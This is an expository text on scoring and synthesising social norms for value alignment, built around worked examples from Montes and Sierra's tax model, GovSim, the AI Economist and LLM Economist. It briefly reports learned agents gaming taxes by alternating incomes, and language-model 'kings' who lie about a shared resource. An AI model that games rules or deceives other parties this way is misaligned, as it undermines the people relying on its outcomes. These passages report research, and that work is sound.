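The cautious norm scores 0.9 and wins. CVaR ranges from the worst case, when α is small enough, to the ordinary average, when α = 100%. For these two norms, the cautious one wins whenever α is below 20%.

Majumdar and Pavone give six axioms for a sensible measure of risk, and CVaR satisfies all of them. One is *subadditivity*, which requires that the risk of running two robots together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR at 5% is 80 euros for each of the two robots above and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. The *value at risk*, the lowest cost that is exceeded with a probability of at most 5%, violates subadditivity because it is 0 for each robot but 100 for the pair. According to Majumdar and Pavone, banking regulators changed their guidelines in 2014 to replace value at risk with CVaR.

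The axioms assume that costs are in money, so that a cost of 100 is ten times as bad as a cost of 10. A grade between -1 and 1 rarely has such a clear meaning. CVaR also needs more simulated paths than the average does, because with 500 paths and α = 1% it is calculated from only five of them. Another axiom, *law invariance*, requires equal risk scores for any two cases with the same distribution of costs. A norm that always endangers the same pedestrian then scores the same as one that spreads an equal danger over everyone, so a designer who considers the first norm worse also needs a fairness feature.

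### Apples and time-outs

Researchers who simulate whole societies usually report several features side by side. An influential early example is Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Twelve learning agents collect apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain nearby and not at all once an area is bare. Agents can also hit one another with a beam that removes the victim from the game for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe such a society, and use four:

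- *Efficiency*: the apples that all agents collect, divided by the length of the episode.
- *Equality*: 1 - G, computed from each agent's total.
- *Sustainability*: the average time at which agents collect their apples.
- *Peace*: the average number of agents who are not in a time-out.

If the apples run out halfway through a 1,000-step episode, sustainability is at most 500, and about 250 if the agents collected at a steady rate until then. The measure has a loophole, since agents could also raise it by starting late.

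At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they harvested so well that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and slightly surpassed their original levels. Peace declined steadily, because the agents had learned to knock one another out, which left fewer of them to harvest. Anyone who looked only at efficiency and sustainability would have concluded that the agents had solved the problem of overharvesting. Inequality also rose on maps with walled areas, where it was easier to keep others out.

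### Language models sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar test for language models, called GovSim. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, then talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit of 100 tons. Together they can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. Two other versions, about pasture and pollution, use the same mathematics.

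GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Llama-3-70B let it collapse in the first month of every run but still scored 90.7 out of 100 for equality, because the agents divided the last harvest fairly evenly. With five agents, the equality score, 1 - G, can't fall below 20 out of 100. Equality did fall, from 94.4 to 71.7, when Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents, and the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

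GovSim also reports *over-usage*, the share of actions that exceed the sustainable amount. The printed formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. Five agents who take 20 tons each would empty the lake, but over-usage would be 0 because none of them exceeds the 50-ton limit. The reported results can't come from this formula, because at most one agent in five can take more than half the lake, and Llama-3-70B's over-usage was 38.7%.

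*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) instead compares what each agent takes with an equal share of the limit, which also shows who is responsible. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that doubles each round but cannot exceed 120 dollars. In some games one of them is a "boss", who chooses after seeing what the others took, or a "king", who can also take everything that remains. Among six models with detailed results, the survival rate fell by an average of 53.3% with a boss, 76.7% with a king, and 86.7% with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool.

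Borah used GovSim's measure of efficiency, which compares the total harvest with the largest sustainable one, but changed what the agents earn. An agent earns a third of a dollar for each dollar it takes, and the four agents split a full dollar for each dollar left in the pool. The group therefore earns the most, 1,440 dollars over 12 rounds, when it takes nothing and its efficiency is 0. In the game without a boss or king, GPT-5 had a perfect efficiency of 1 and earned 925 dollars, while GPT-4o had an efficiency of 0.81 and earned 1,052 dollars. After a small change in the rules, a feature that works in one system can give higher scores to worse outcomes in another.

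*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's features into one weighted score that emphasises survival and restraint. This makes results easier to compare, but a single number would hide conflicts like the one between peace and sustainability in the apple game.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents write their own norms. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units per round or starves once its savings run out. They propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and live under those that pass. Rehm ran eight models five times each. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted to the end without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting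 for six comparisons.

When the lake could support only four agents, laws hardly helped, and only 2.5% of runs succeeded. On average, fewer than one of the five agents survived, yet the Gini index was just 8.7 out of 100. Letting the models reason at length before deciding raised the success rate to 27.5%, but the Gini index doubled to 17.4. A designer who judged these societies by equality alone would have preferred those where almost no agents survived.

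Giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start also raised the success rate to 27.5%. Ten of the 11 successful runs with the treasury kept all five agents, whereas all 11 successful runs with longer reasoning had removed members by law. Rehm's measure of success counts starvation but not exile, so the two approaches score equally. If exiled agents were counted as having nothing, the smallest holding would distinguish the two approaches.

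## Searching for the norms that score best

A designer who has two tax systems can score both and keep the better one. But a tax rate can be any number from 0 to 100%, so there are infinitely many systems to choose from, and the best one may be a combination that nobody has thought of. *Norm synthesis* leaves the choice to a program, which searches for the normative system with the highest alignment score. Montes and Sierra write the task as

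N* = arg max Algn(N), where N ranges over a family of normative systems

### Norms with adjustable numbers

The designer defines the family by writing norms with adjustable parameters, such as the share c in "members of the richest group pay a share c of their wealth each round". Each parameter has a permitted range, and some constrain one another, as when the shares of a public fund must add up to 1. Montes and Sierra advise designers to keep parameters that constrain one another within a single norm, so that the program can remove any norm without breaking a constraint that involves another.

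The programs of Serramia and colleagues choose from a list of finished norms, whereas this search keeps the list fixed and adjusts the norms' numerical parameters. It can find a tax rate that nobody proposed, but it can't add a new kind of norm, such as an inheritance tax when the list doesn't include one.

Many optimisation methods follow the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each parameter changes. Here the designer has only a simulation, with no formula linking tax rates to the score. With 500 paths per score, sampling error can easily hide the effect of raising a single rate by a percentage point, so the gradient is hard to estimate by making small changes and simulating again. Trying every combination is not feasible either. The tax model has 12 parameters, 11 of which can vary freely, so even ten levels for each would give 100 billion tax systems. Montes and Sierra therefore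 recommend methods that need only the scores, such as simulated annealing or the genetic algorithm they use.

### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and breeds the better ones. In the tax model it works as follows:

1. Create 100 tax systems with random parameters.
2. Score each one by simulating 500 paths of 10 rounds.
3. Draw two systems at random and keep the one with the higher score as a parent. Do the same again for the other parent.
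4. Mix the parents. Each parameter of the offspring comes from the interval between the parents' numbers, extended by a quarter of its length at both ends. Parents with rates of 20% and 40% can therefore have offspring with any rate from 15% to 45%. Adjust the shares of the fund so that they add up to 1.
5. When there are enough offspring, let them replace the old population, except that the five best old systems take the places of the five worst new ones.
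6. Return to step 2, unless the best score has passed 0.9, 50 generations have gone by without a new best system, or the search has reached 500 generations.

Genetic algorithms usually also make random changes, called mutations, to the offspring. Montes and Sierra explain in their 2021 paper that they left mutations out because the wider interval in step 4 already lets the search explore. Step 5 ensures that the search never loses its best systems. Each generation takes 50,000 simulated histories, or half a million rounds of taxation, so a search that runs to the limit simulates about 250 million rounds.

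The search stops once a score passes 0.9, so its result meets the designer's standard but may not be the best possible. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to favor norms that scored well partly by chance, so the designer should score the chosen norms again on fresh paths.

### Two tax systems

Each round, the program ranks the 200 agents, including the 10 tax evaders, by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Agents pay a share of their wealth into a fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to the groups. Everyone in a group, including evaders, receives the same amount. An evader who is caught pays the tax plus a surcharge, up to everything it owns.

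Montes and Sierra ran one search for equality and one for fairness, which in this model means that evaders end up in the poorest group. The table lists rates and shares from the poorest group to the richest:

| Norm | Parameters | Best system for equality | Best system for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Tax rate for each group | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Redistribution | Each group's share of the fund | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
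| Detection | Chance of catching an evader, at most 50% | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | Surcharge for caught evaders | 61% | 56% |
| Score | | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The system for equality resembles a flat tax with equal payments to everyone. Suppose all agents paid 27% and nobody evaded. Each round would shrink the gaps between agents by 27% while average wealth rose slightly. After ten rounds the Gini index would have fallen from 0.33 to about 0.013, for a score of about 0.97. Many other rates would also give scores above 0.9, so there is probably no particular reason why the second-richest group pays a higher rate than the richest.

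In the sample history that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders end up among the richest agents, because they often pay nothing but still receive their share of the fund. This has little effect on the Gini index, since there are only 10 evaders. The pattern is also stronger in this sample than on average, as the system's average fairness score of -0.28 implies that about 36% of evaders finish in the poorest group.

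Under the system for fairness, an average of 9.65 of the 10 evaders finish in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra attribute this to the norms taking money from the richest groups, where undetected evaders gather, and giving it to the middle group, which consists mostly of honest agents. They note that neither the fine nor the chance of detection is especially high.

But an evader pays no tax unless it is caught, however high the rate. An evader caught in the second-richest group owes 0.72 × 1.56 = 1.12 times its wealth, and one caught in the richest group owes 0.66 × 1.56 = 1.03 times, so both lose everything. The chance of avoiding detection for all ten rounds is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. Once an evader is poor it tends to stay poor, because the poorest group receives only 2% of the fund. At least 30 of the 40 agents in that group are honest and just as likely to stay poor, but the measure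 of fairness does not include them.

### Dividing the credit among norms

Montes and Sierra use the *Shapley value* to measure how much each norm contributes to a tax system's score, since the score alone does not show which norms matter. In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Suppose detection and a fine each add nothing to fairness alone, but together add 0.4. Whichever norm the designer introduces second adds the whole 0.4, so averaging over both orders gives each norm 0.2.

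The Shapley value of norm i is its average gain over all possible orders:

φᵢ = sum over all sets N′ of the other norms of [ |N′|! × (|N| - |N′| - 1)! / |N|! ] × [Algn(N′ with i) - Algn(N′)]

Here |N| is the number of norms in the system and |N′| is the number in the set. With four norms there are 24 orders, but only 16 different sets to simulate.

The program can't simply delete a norm, because a round of the tax model needs a number for every parameter. It instead resets the norm's parameters to those of the do-nothing baseline, which gives each group a fifth of the (empty) fund. The results for the two systems are:

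| Norm | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Score minus baseline | 0.95 - 0.34 = 0.61 | 0.93 - (-0.59) = 1.52 |

The last two rows necessarily agree, because the gains in any order sum to the full system's score minus the baseline's. Their agreement therefore confirms the arithmetic but not the individual values, which could all be somewhat wrong and still add up.

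The 2021 paper lists the same two tax systems but gives slightly different Shapley values, with 0.08 for detection under equality and 0.41 for the fine under fairness. The fine's value of 0.01 for equality could therefore easily be sampling noise, and so could the order of the three largest values for fairness, which are within 0.04 of one another. Redistribution's 0.03 for equality is borderline. With 500 separate paths for each set of norms, the standard error of a Shapley value can reach 0.026, but it is probably much smaller for equality because each grade depends on all 200 agents.

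Most of the equalising happens when the tax money comes back in equal amounts, although Montes and Sierra infer from the low value for redistribution that collecting the taxes is what narrows the wealth distribution. A tax that takes the same share from everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the tax rates for equality are nearly flat. If each group starts at its average wealth of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, the first collection lowers the Gini index between the groups only from 0.320 to 0.315. Redistribution has a low value because the baseline already divides the fund equally, so "removing" the norm changes little.

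The baseline is also not unique. Without taxes the fund is empty, so any way of dividing it leaves the state unchanged and could serve as the baseline. If the baseline gave the whole fund to the richest group, redistribution would get much more of the credit for equality. A Shapley value measures what a norm adds compared with a particular baseline, so the designer has to choose the baseline as carefully as the norm.

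Montes and Sierra also found that adding a norm can lower the score for the fairness system but not for the equality system. This is probably because taxes without detection make honest agents pay while evaders keep their money, which also helps explain why collection gets only 0.19. The number of norm sets to simulate grows quickly, and 20 norms would give more than a million.

### Taxpayers who learn

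In this tax model, nobody works less when taxes rise. If there were no evaders, a norm that took everything from everyone each round and returned it in equal amounts would score a perfect 1 for equality. A search for realistic tax rates would need a model in which taxpayers respond to those rates.

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), the agents and the planner that taxes them both learn. Agents on a grid gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. More skilled agents earn more per house. Each agent tries to maximise its utility, which rises with its coins (but more slowly the more it has) and falls with the labour it does. A game lasts ten "years" of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal amounts.

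The planner maximises one of two objectives. The first is the sum of the agents' utilities, with a higher weight for those who earn less. The second is productivity times equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 - G × N/(N - 1), where G is the Gini index and N is the number of agents. The factor N/(N - 1) lets equality reach 0 even in small groups.

The agents and the planner are neural networks that learn by trial and error. The search uses gradients estimated from simulated histories, and one experiment took about a billion training steps. Training the agents and planner at the same time is unstable because when taxes change, the agents have to adjust their behaviour, which in turn changes which taxes are best. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the agents to widely varying random taxes before the planner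 began to optimise.

They first tested the method in a simpler economy, in which 100 agents each choose once how much to work. Economic theory has an answer for this case, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

tax rate = (1 - g) / (1 - g + a × e)

Here g is the average weight the planner gives to people above the income in question, and a describes how incomes are distributed around it. The elasticity e measures how much people reduce their income when taxes rise. The learned taxes closely matched Saez's, which is good evidence that the method works where the right answer is known.

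With four agents in the building economy, the planner beat Saez's formula by 8% on weighted utility and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the same system, reported a 16% gain in equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower.

Saez's formula does worse here partly because it assumes that one agent's choices don't affect another's income. When Zheng and colleagues raised the tax on high incomes, the most skilled agent bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although the tax did not apply to them. Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.87 from incomes and taxes, but the formula produced the best results with an elasticity of about 3. With g = 0.4 and a = 2, this change would lower the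 tax rate from 26% to 9%.

High earners also learned to game the tax by alternating between years of high and low income. This lowers their tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins in a year and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80, but one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 60. If the two rates were swapped, the alternating agent would pay 60 and the steady one 40. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under US federal rates, which rise with income. The planner still beat the other tax systems, since it had learned its rates while the agents were gaming them.

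A designer who fixed the agents' behaviour in advance would probably have missed this trick. But learning agents can only find tricks that the simulation allows. *The AI Economist* has no tax havens, for example, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on leaving out such responses. The ranking also depends on the objective. Saez's formula always scored higher than the US federal rates on weighted utility, but often scored lower on equality times productivity.

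The 2020 paper also tested the taxes on people, who played a simplified version of the game online in groups of four and earned real money. The researchers used one fixed set of tax rates from the simulations, divided the income brackets by three because people produced less, and removed trading because they had no usable interface for it. On equality times productivity, the learned taxes did about as well as Saez's formula and the US federal rates, and only their lead over having no taxes was statistically significant. But they beat all three alternatives on a measure of utility that gives more weight to poorer players.

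The 16% lead over Saez's formula therefore did not reappear with people. Human players also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, which the simulated agents had not learned to do. Testing with people is still a stronger test than simulation alone, but a five-minute game with four players is far simpler than an economy. Zheng and colleagues used no outside data in the 2021 work and state that the results are not ready for real policy. A data-driven follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also describes itself as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies.

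### Language models as taxpayers and planners

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained networks with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model simulates 100 workers, each with a short biography, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Their hourly earnings come from a distribution fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week.

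The same model plays the planner, which reads a summary of past results and the best tax rates so far, then changes the rate for each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. This search also uses no gradients, but its candidates come from a language model rather than a rule for mixing parents. The planner has instructions to explore and to return to rates that worked well. With both, it reached 84.9% of the best possible welfare. It reached 77.9% without the instruction to explore and 63.0% without the instruction to return to good rates.

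The length of the tax year also mattered. The planner reached 62.3% of the best possible welfare with 8 steps per year and 90.0% with 128. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new taxes, so a planner with short years scored each tax system before workers had adjusted to it. Any search over norms faces this problem when agents adapt slowly.

In the paper's detailed results, the planner's taxes raised welfare less than a version of Saez's approach did, although the abstract says they improve on Saez's solutions. With seven brackets, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates, while the version of Saez's approach raised it by 114%. Saez's approach also did better with three brackets. Karten and colleagues found both of the better tax schedules by adjusting the planner's solution, so that solution was at least close enough to be a useful starting point.

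The 93% gain is also hard to interpret. In the seven-bracket experiment, workers lose utility when they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that one badly placed bracket halves a worker's utility. Satisfying dissatisfied workers could therefore double welfare by itself. In the example they plot, a worker's utility starts about 30,000 units below what it would be without the penalty and almost reaches that level by the end.

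In another experiment, the workers voted each year on who should be the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third got about 25% less utility than the other two. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good planner took over and drifted under a poor one.

The main results include no tax gaming, perhaps because workers can choose only their hours. The starting distribution of earnings matches census data well, but Karten and colleagues drew characteristics such as age and occupation separately, so the combinations are only roughly realistic. They also did not test whether workers respond to taxes as real people do, which matters because a search for tax rates depends mostly on behaviour.

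*TaxAgent* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for language models. It compared four tax systems and found that a language-model planner achieved the best social outcome, ahead of Saez's formula, by raising equality without much loss of productivity. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) replaces the single planner with several governments that learn at once. Each government's best tax rates then depend on what the others do, so there may be no single system that scores best.

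### Revising norms while the system runs

A search in simulation ends before the norms take effect. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) argues that such norms risk losing relevance in open systems that never shut down, because designers can't foresee everything and both the agents and the system's goals change. One remedy is to revise the norms at run time. Montes and Sierra's 2021 paper describes earlier work in which a "norm engine" monitors the running system and updates the norms when it detects conflicts.

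Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, study norms backed by sanctions. They define a revision as replacing one set of norms with another to make the system more likely to have the properties its designer wants. A revision can be a relaxation, a strengthening or a general alteration, depending on how the new set relates to the old one. For example, raising a speed limit relaxes the norm, lowering it strengthens the norm, and replacing it with a ban on overtaking is an alteration. Their analysis is preliminary and theoretical, and focuses on relaxation and strengthening.

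Data from a running system reflect how the agents actually behave, but they are much scarcer than simulated data. The genetic algorithm could draw on 50,000 simulated histories per generation, whereas a real market has only one history. Suppose the bicycle platform doubles its fine for lying, and the number of liars among 100 sellers falls from 12 to 8. If sellers decide independently, a drop this large could easily arise by chance. The sellers may also have changed in the meantime.

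The platform could instead test both fines at the same time, each on a randomly chosen half of the sellers. This would separate the effect of the fine from other changes, though it would need many more than 100 sellers to detect a small effect. Some sellers would also pay a different fine from others for the same lie, which a platform that values equal treatment might not accept even for a short trial.

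## Several values and several people at once

A tax authority that wants both equality and fairness will have to choose between systems that do better on equality and systems that do better on fairness. Montes and Sierra handle this with an *aggregation function*, which combines a state's grades for several values into a single grade between -1 and 1. Choosing the function is a moral decision because it determines how much of one value the authority will give up for another.

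### Four ways to compare normative systems

The simplest function is a weighted sum, w × equality + (1 - w) × fairness, with w between 0 and 1. It lets a high grade for one value make up for a low grade for the other.

Montes and Sierra wanted a more demanding rule, so they multiply the grades. The result is high only if both grades are high. Two negative grades would give a positive product, so they reverse the sign in that case:

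combined grade = -(equality × fairness) if both are negative, and equality × fairness otherwise

The minimum rule rates a system by the value it serves worst. A Pareto comparison considers each value separately. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. If neither system dominates the other, they are unranked.

Montes and Sierra ran their genetic algorithm on the tax model again, once with the product as the target and once with the minimum. The last column below is the plain average of the first two scores:

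| System tuned for | Equality | Fairness | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 | 0.34 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| No taxes (baseline) | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 | -0.13 |

All four tax systems dominate the baseline, but none dominates another. Tuning for fairness raises equality from 0.34 to 0.60 as a side effect, because the uneven redistribution that keeps evaders poor also narrows the overall spread of wealth.

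The system tuned for the minimum has the highest fine of the four, an 85% surcharge, but it scores lower on fairness than the system tuned for the product, which has a 77% surcharge. Montes and Sierra take this as further evidence that evaders' poverty does not come from the penalties aimed only at them.

### Compatible values

Several values are *compatible to degree d* under a normative system if the system scores at least d on each of them. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.60 under the system tuned for fairness, but only to degree -0.28 under the one tuned for equality. Maximizing the minimum score means searching for the system with the highest possible d, and this search reached 0.74. Montes and Sierra concede that this is not much better than the 0.71 they got by maximizing the product of the scores.

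The minimum here is the lower of the two values' average grades, which can differ from the average of the lower grade in each history. Suppose a norm leads with equal odds to a state graded 1 for equality and -1 for fairness, or to a state with the grades reversed. Each value averages 0, so the lower average is 0. But the lower grade is -1 in both histories, so the average of the lower grades is -1. In general, the average of the lower grades is never higher than the lower average.

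A society has only one history, so a designer who wants both values to be well satisfied in it should grade each final state by the lower of its two value scores and then average those grades. Averaging each value across the final states first and then taking the lower average is more suitable if the norm will apply in many separate places and good results for fairness in one place can make up for bad results in another.

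The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is lower than both, so a system can score 0.71 and 0.88 on the two values but only 0.66 on the combination. Product scores are therefore not comparable with scores for single values. A weighted average does not have this problem, because it always lies between the scores it combines.

### An improvement that counts as a loss

The product rule also goes wrong when one of the grades is negative. Suppose equality stays at -0.5 while fairness rises from -0.5 to 0.9. The combined grade rises from -0.25 to 0 as fairness reaches neutral, then falls to -0.45 as fairness improves further. So when equality is below zero, a society that is indifferent to fairness gets a higher combined grade than one that is very fair.

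The published results contain a case of this. The system tuned for equality beats the no-tax baseline on both equality and fairness, yet its product score is lower, at -0.26 compared with -0.22. A designer who relied on the product score would therefore choose to have no taxes.

This may also explain why tax collection gets no credit in the system tuned for the product. The Shapley values, which divide the credit for the combined score among the norms, are 0.27 for redistribution, 0.25 for detection, 0.31 for the fine and 0.00 for collection. Montes and Sierra find the zero surprising, since collection gets most of the credit for equality. But collecting taxes without catching evaders raises equality while fairness is still negative, which lowers the product. These losses can cancel collection's gains in other combinations of norms, so a Shapley value of zero does not show that collection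 is useless.

These four values add up to 0.83, but the appendix gives their sum as 0.88, the difference between the system's score of 0.66 and the baseline's -0.22. Rounding explains at most 0.02 of the gap. A sum of 0.83 would imply a score of about 0.61, close to the product of the system's two average scores, 0.71 × 0.88 = 0.62. In the other rows of the table, multiplying the two averages gives nearly the published product. The 0.66 is probably a little too high, perhaps because the search kept the highest of many noisy scores.

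A simple fix is to rescale both grades to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying them, by adding 1 to each grade and halving the result. In the example above, the combined grade then rises from 0.06 to 0.24. Without this fix, the rule is safe only when the search compares systems that score above zero on both values.

### Where each scale puts its zero

Montes and Sierra keep every grade between -1 and 1 to make values easier to compare, but the same grade can still mean different things for different values. Placing evaders at random gives a fairness grade of about -0.6, while the random starting wealth gives an equality grade of about 0.34. Fairness therefore counts as the far more urgent problem under the minimum rule. To score 0.74 on both values, a system has to raise fairness by 1.33 and equality by only 0.40.

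The designer could just as well have scored fairness as 0 when evaders are spread at random across the groups, since they are then no poorer than anyone else, while keeping 1 for when all of them are in the poorest group. Under the system tuned for the minimum, 87% of evaders are in the poorest group, so fairness would score (0.87 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.84 instead of 0.74. Equality would then have the lowest score, and a new search would change the taxes to favour it.

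The rules differ in which changes of scale can alter their ranking of normative systems:

| Rule | Adding a constant to one value's scores | Multiplying one value's scores by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect | Can change the ranking |
| Product (all scores positive) | Can change the ranking | No effect |
| Minimum | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking |
| Pareto comparison | No effect | No effect |

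A designer who is unsure where the neutral point, or zero, lies on each scale can still use a weighted sum, as long as the weights reflect how much one step on each scale is worth. The minimum rule requires a defensible zero and unit for every value.

### Searching for many compromises at once

Pareto comparison makes the fewest assumptions, but it usually leaves many systems that no other system dominates. These systems form the *Pareto front*. One could look for the front by searching with many different weights, but weighted sums miss some compromises. If three systems score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two values, no choice of weights ranks the third one first, although it is the only one that scores above zero on both.

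Riad and colleagues instead use evolutionary algorithms that keep a population of undominated candidates. They extend the tax model to five values. The government wants equality and the middle wealth group wants fairness. The richest group wants a large share of all wealth, the second-richest wants a large gain from each round, the poorest wants a low tax rate, and the second-poorest has no value of its own. The researchers ran four algorithms 30 times each and compared them by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that the front dominates, measured from a poor reference point.

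With only equality and fairness, the NSGA-II algorithm had the highest average hypervolume, at 0.90, and MOMBI2 had the lowest, at 0.03. With all five values, MOMBI2 was statistically tied for first place at 0.38 and NSGA-II came last at 0.32. A designer should therefore try several algorithms, because an algorithm's performance with two values is a poor predictor of its performance with five.

Some of the reported conflicts between values follow from how the values are defined. At nearly perfect equality, the richest fifth must own about a fifth of all wealth. When the search maximised that group's share instead, the share reached 0.999 and equality fell to -0.60, which is the value of 1 - 2G when one fifth owns everything and divides it evenly. The fairness scores are harder to trust because some are as high as 7, although the printed formula cannot give a value above 1.

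With more values, the front also rules out fewer candidates. If 210 candidates had random, independent scores, about 6 would be undominated on two values and about 69 on five. Somebody then has to choose among them, and in a later version of the work, Riad and colleagues let the 200 agents vote. For two values, the winning system scored 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, which would dominate the system that Montes and Sierra tuned for the minimum. Riad and colleagues compare it only with the two systems that were each tuned for one value. The winner catches 92% of evaders, despite a stated cap of 50%, and its printed redistribution shares add up to 276% instead of 100%, so its scores may come from looser constraints.

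Another weakness of the vote is that it doesn't express the agents' values. Each agent picks a norm to prioritise at random, then votes for the system that gives that norm's parameters the highest numbers. In the election with five values, the winning system taxed the poorest group at 71%, the highest rate of all, although a low tax was the only thing that group wanted.

### Averaging over values or over people

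People can also disagree about how well a norm serves each value. Sierra and colleagues describe two routes from individual judgements to a single number. One can combine each person's judgements across values and then combine the results across people, or combine everyone's judgements of each value and then combine the results across values. The two routes give the same result with plain averages, but not in general.

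Suppose Ana grades a tax 0.8 for equality and 0 for fairness, while Ben grades it 0 for equality and 0.8 for fairness. Someone who takes the minimum over values and the average over people gets two different answers:

- Values first: Ana's minimum is 0 and so is Ben's, so the average is 0.
- People first: equality averages 0.4 and so does fairness, so the minimum is 0.4.

Suppose both people grade a second tax 0.3 on both values. It scores 0.3 whichever order the designer uses. It ranks above the first tax if the designer combines values first, and below it if the designer combines people first.

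Weights that differ between people have a similar effect. If Ana cares only about equality and Ben only about fairness, the first tax scores 0.8 for each of them, so the average is 0.8. Averaging the grades and the weights over people first gives only 0.4, because the averages don't show that each person approves of the tax on the value they care about. Combining values first applies each person's own weights to their own grades, so it is the better default when people's priorities differ. Combining people first makes more sense if a community has debated each value separately and agreed on how to interpret it.

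Adding up people's scores is also only one way to combine them. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) considers people who share an environment but reward different things in it. It describes summing their reward functions, which maximises utilitarian welfare, as the naive answer. Since each person can in theory rank every possible policy, a designer could instead treat the choice of policy as an election. Rankings avoid the assumption that Ana's 0.8 means as much as Ben's, but they can produce cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

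*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even someone who accepts adding up utilities as an ideal may often do better in practice with a non-utilitarian rule. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats equal weighting, consensus, helping the worst-off and random choice as expressions of different moral priorities. It also recommends that researchers report who sets any safety limits on the outcome and whether these limits suppress some groups more than others. The same questions apply when a designer rules out certain norms before scoring starts.

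### When everyone pursues their own value

A designer's combined score may matter little if the agents pursue their own values. In their work on the prisoner's dilemma, Montes and Sierra define an *alignment equilibrium* as a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own alignment score by changing only its own strategy. It is a Nash equilibrium with alignment scores in place of payoffs. A set of strategies is Pareto optimal if no other set would raise one agent's alignment without lowering another's.

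Each player, α and β, has one of two values, equality or personal gain. For personal gain, earning 0, 3, 6 or 9 in a round scores -1, -1/3, 1/3 or 1. In one set of experiments, each player cooperates with a fixed probability. If both value gain, both always defect, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They also both defect if α values gain and β values equality, because α defects whatever β does and β copies α to keep their totals equal. This equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, since if both cooperated, α would do better and β would still have perfect equality.

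When both players value equality, constant mutual cooperation and constant mutual defection are equilibria, but cooperating with the same probability is not always one, contrary to what Montes and Sierra report. Suppose β cooperates 10% of the time. In a single round, α's choice differs from β's 18% of the time if α also cooperates at 10%, but only 10% of the time if α always defects. Over ten rounds, by Montes and Sierra's own formula, the equality score is about 0.74 if α always defects and about 0.67 if α matches β's rate, so α has a reason to deviate.

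In the other experiments, α can respond to β's moves, while β still cooperates with a fixed probability. If α values equality and β values gain, α plays tit-for-tat, so β earns most by always cooperating, and the outcome is Pareto optimal. If they swap values, both end up defecting, so the outcome depends on which player holds which value.

A designer could use this idea to score each norm by the behaviour that would persist under it. Montes and Sierra leave taxes and fines in such games to later work, as well as the conditions under which an alignment equilibrium exists.

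### One value system for a whole society

Another approach is to agree on the importance of each value before scoring any norms. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treat this as an optimisation problem. The consensus is the value system closest to everyone's own, and a parameter p determines how to add up the distances. In the simplest case, with one number per person, the consensus c minimises

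sum of |xᵢ - c|^p over all people i

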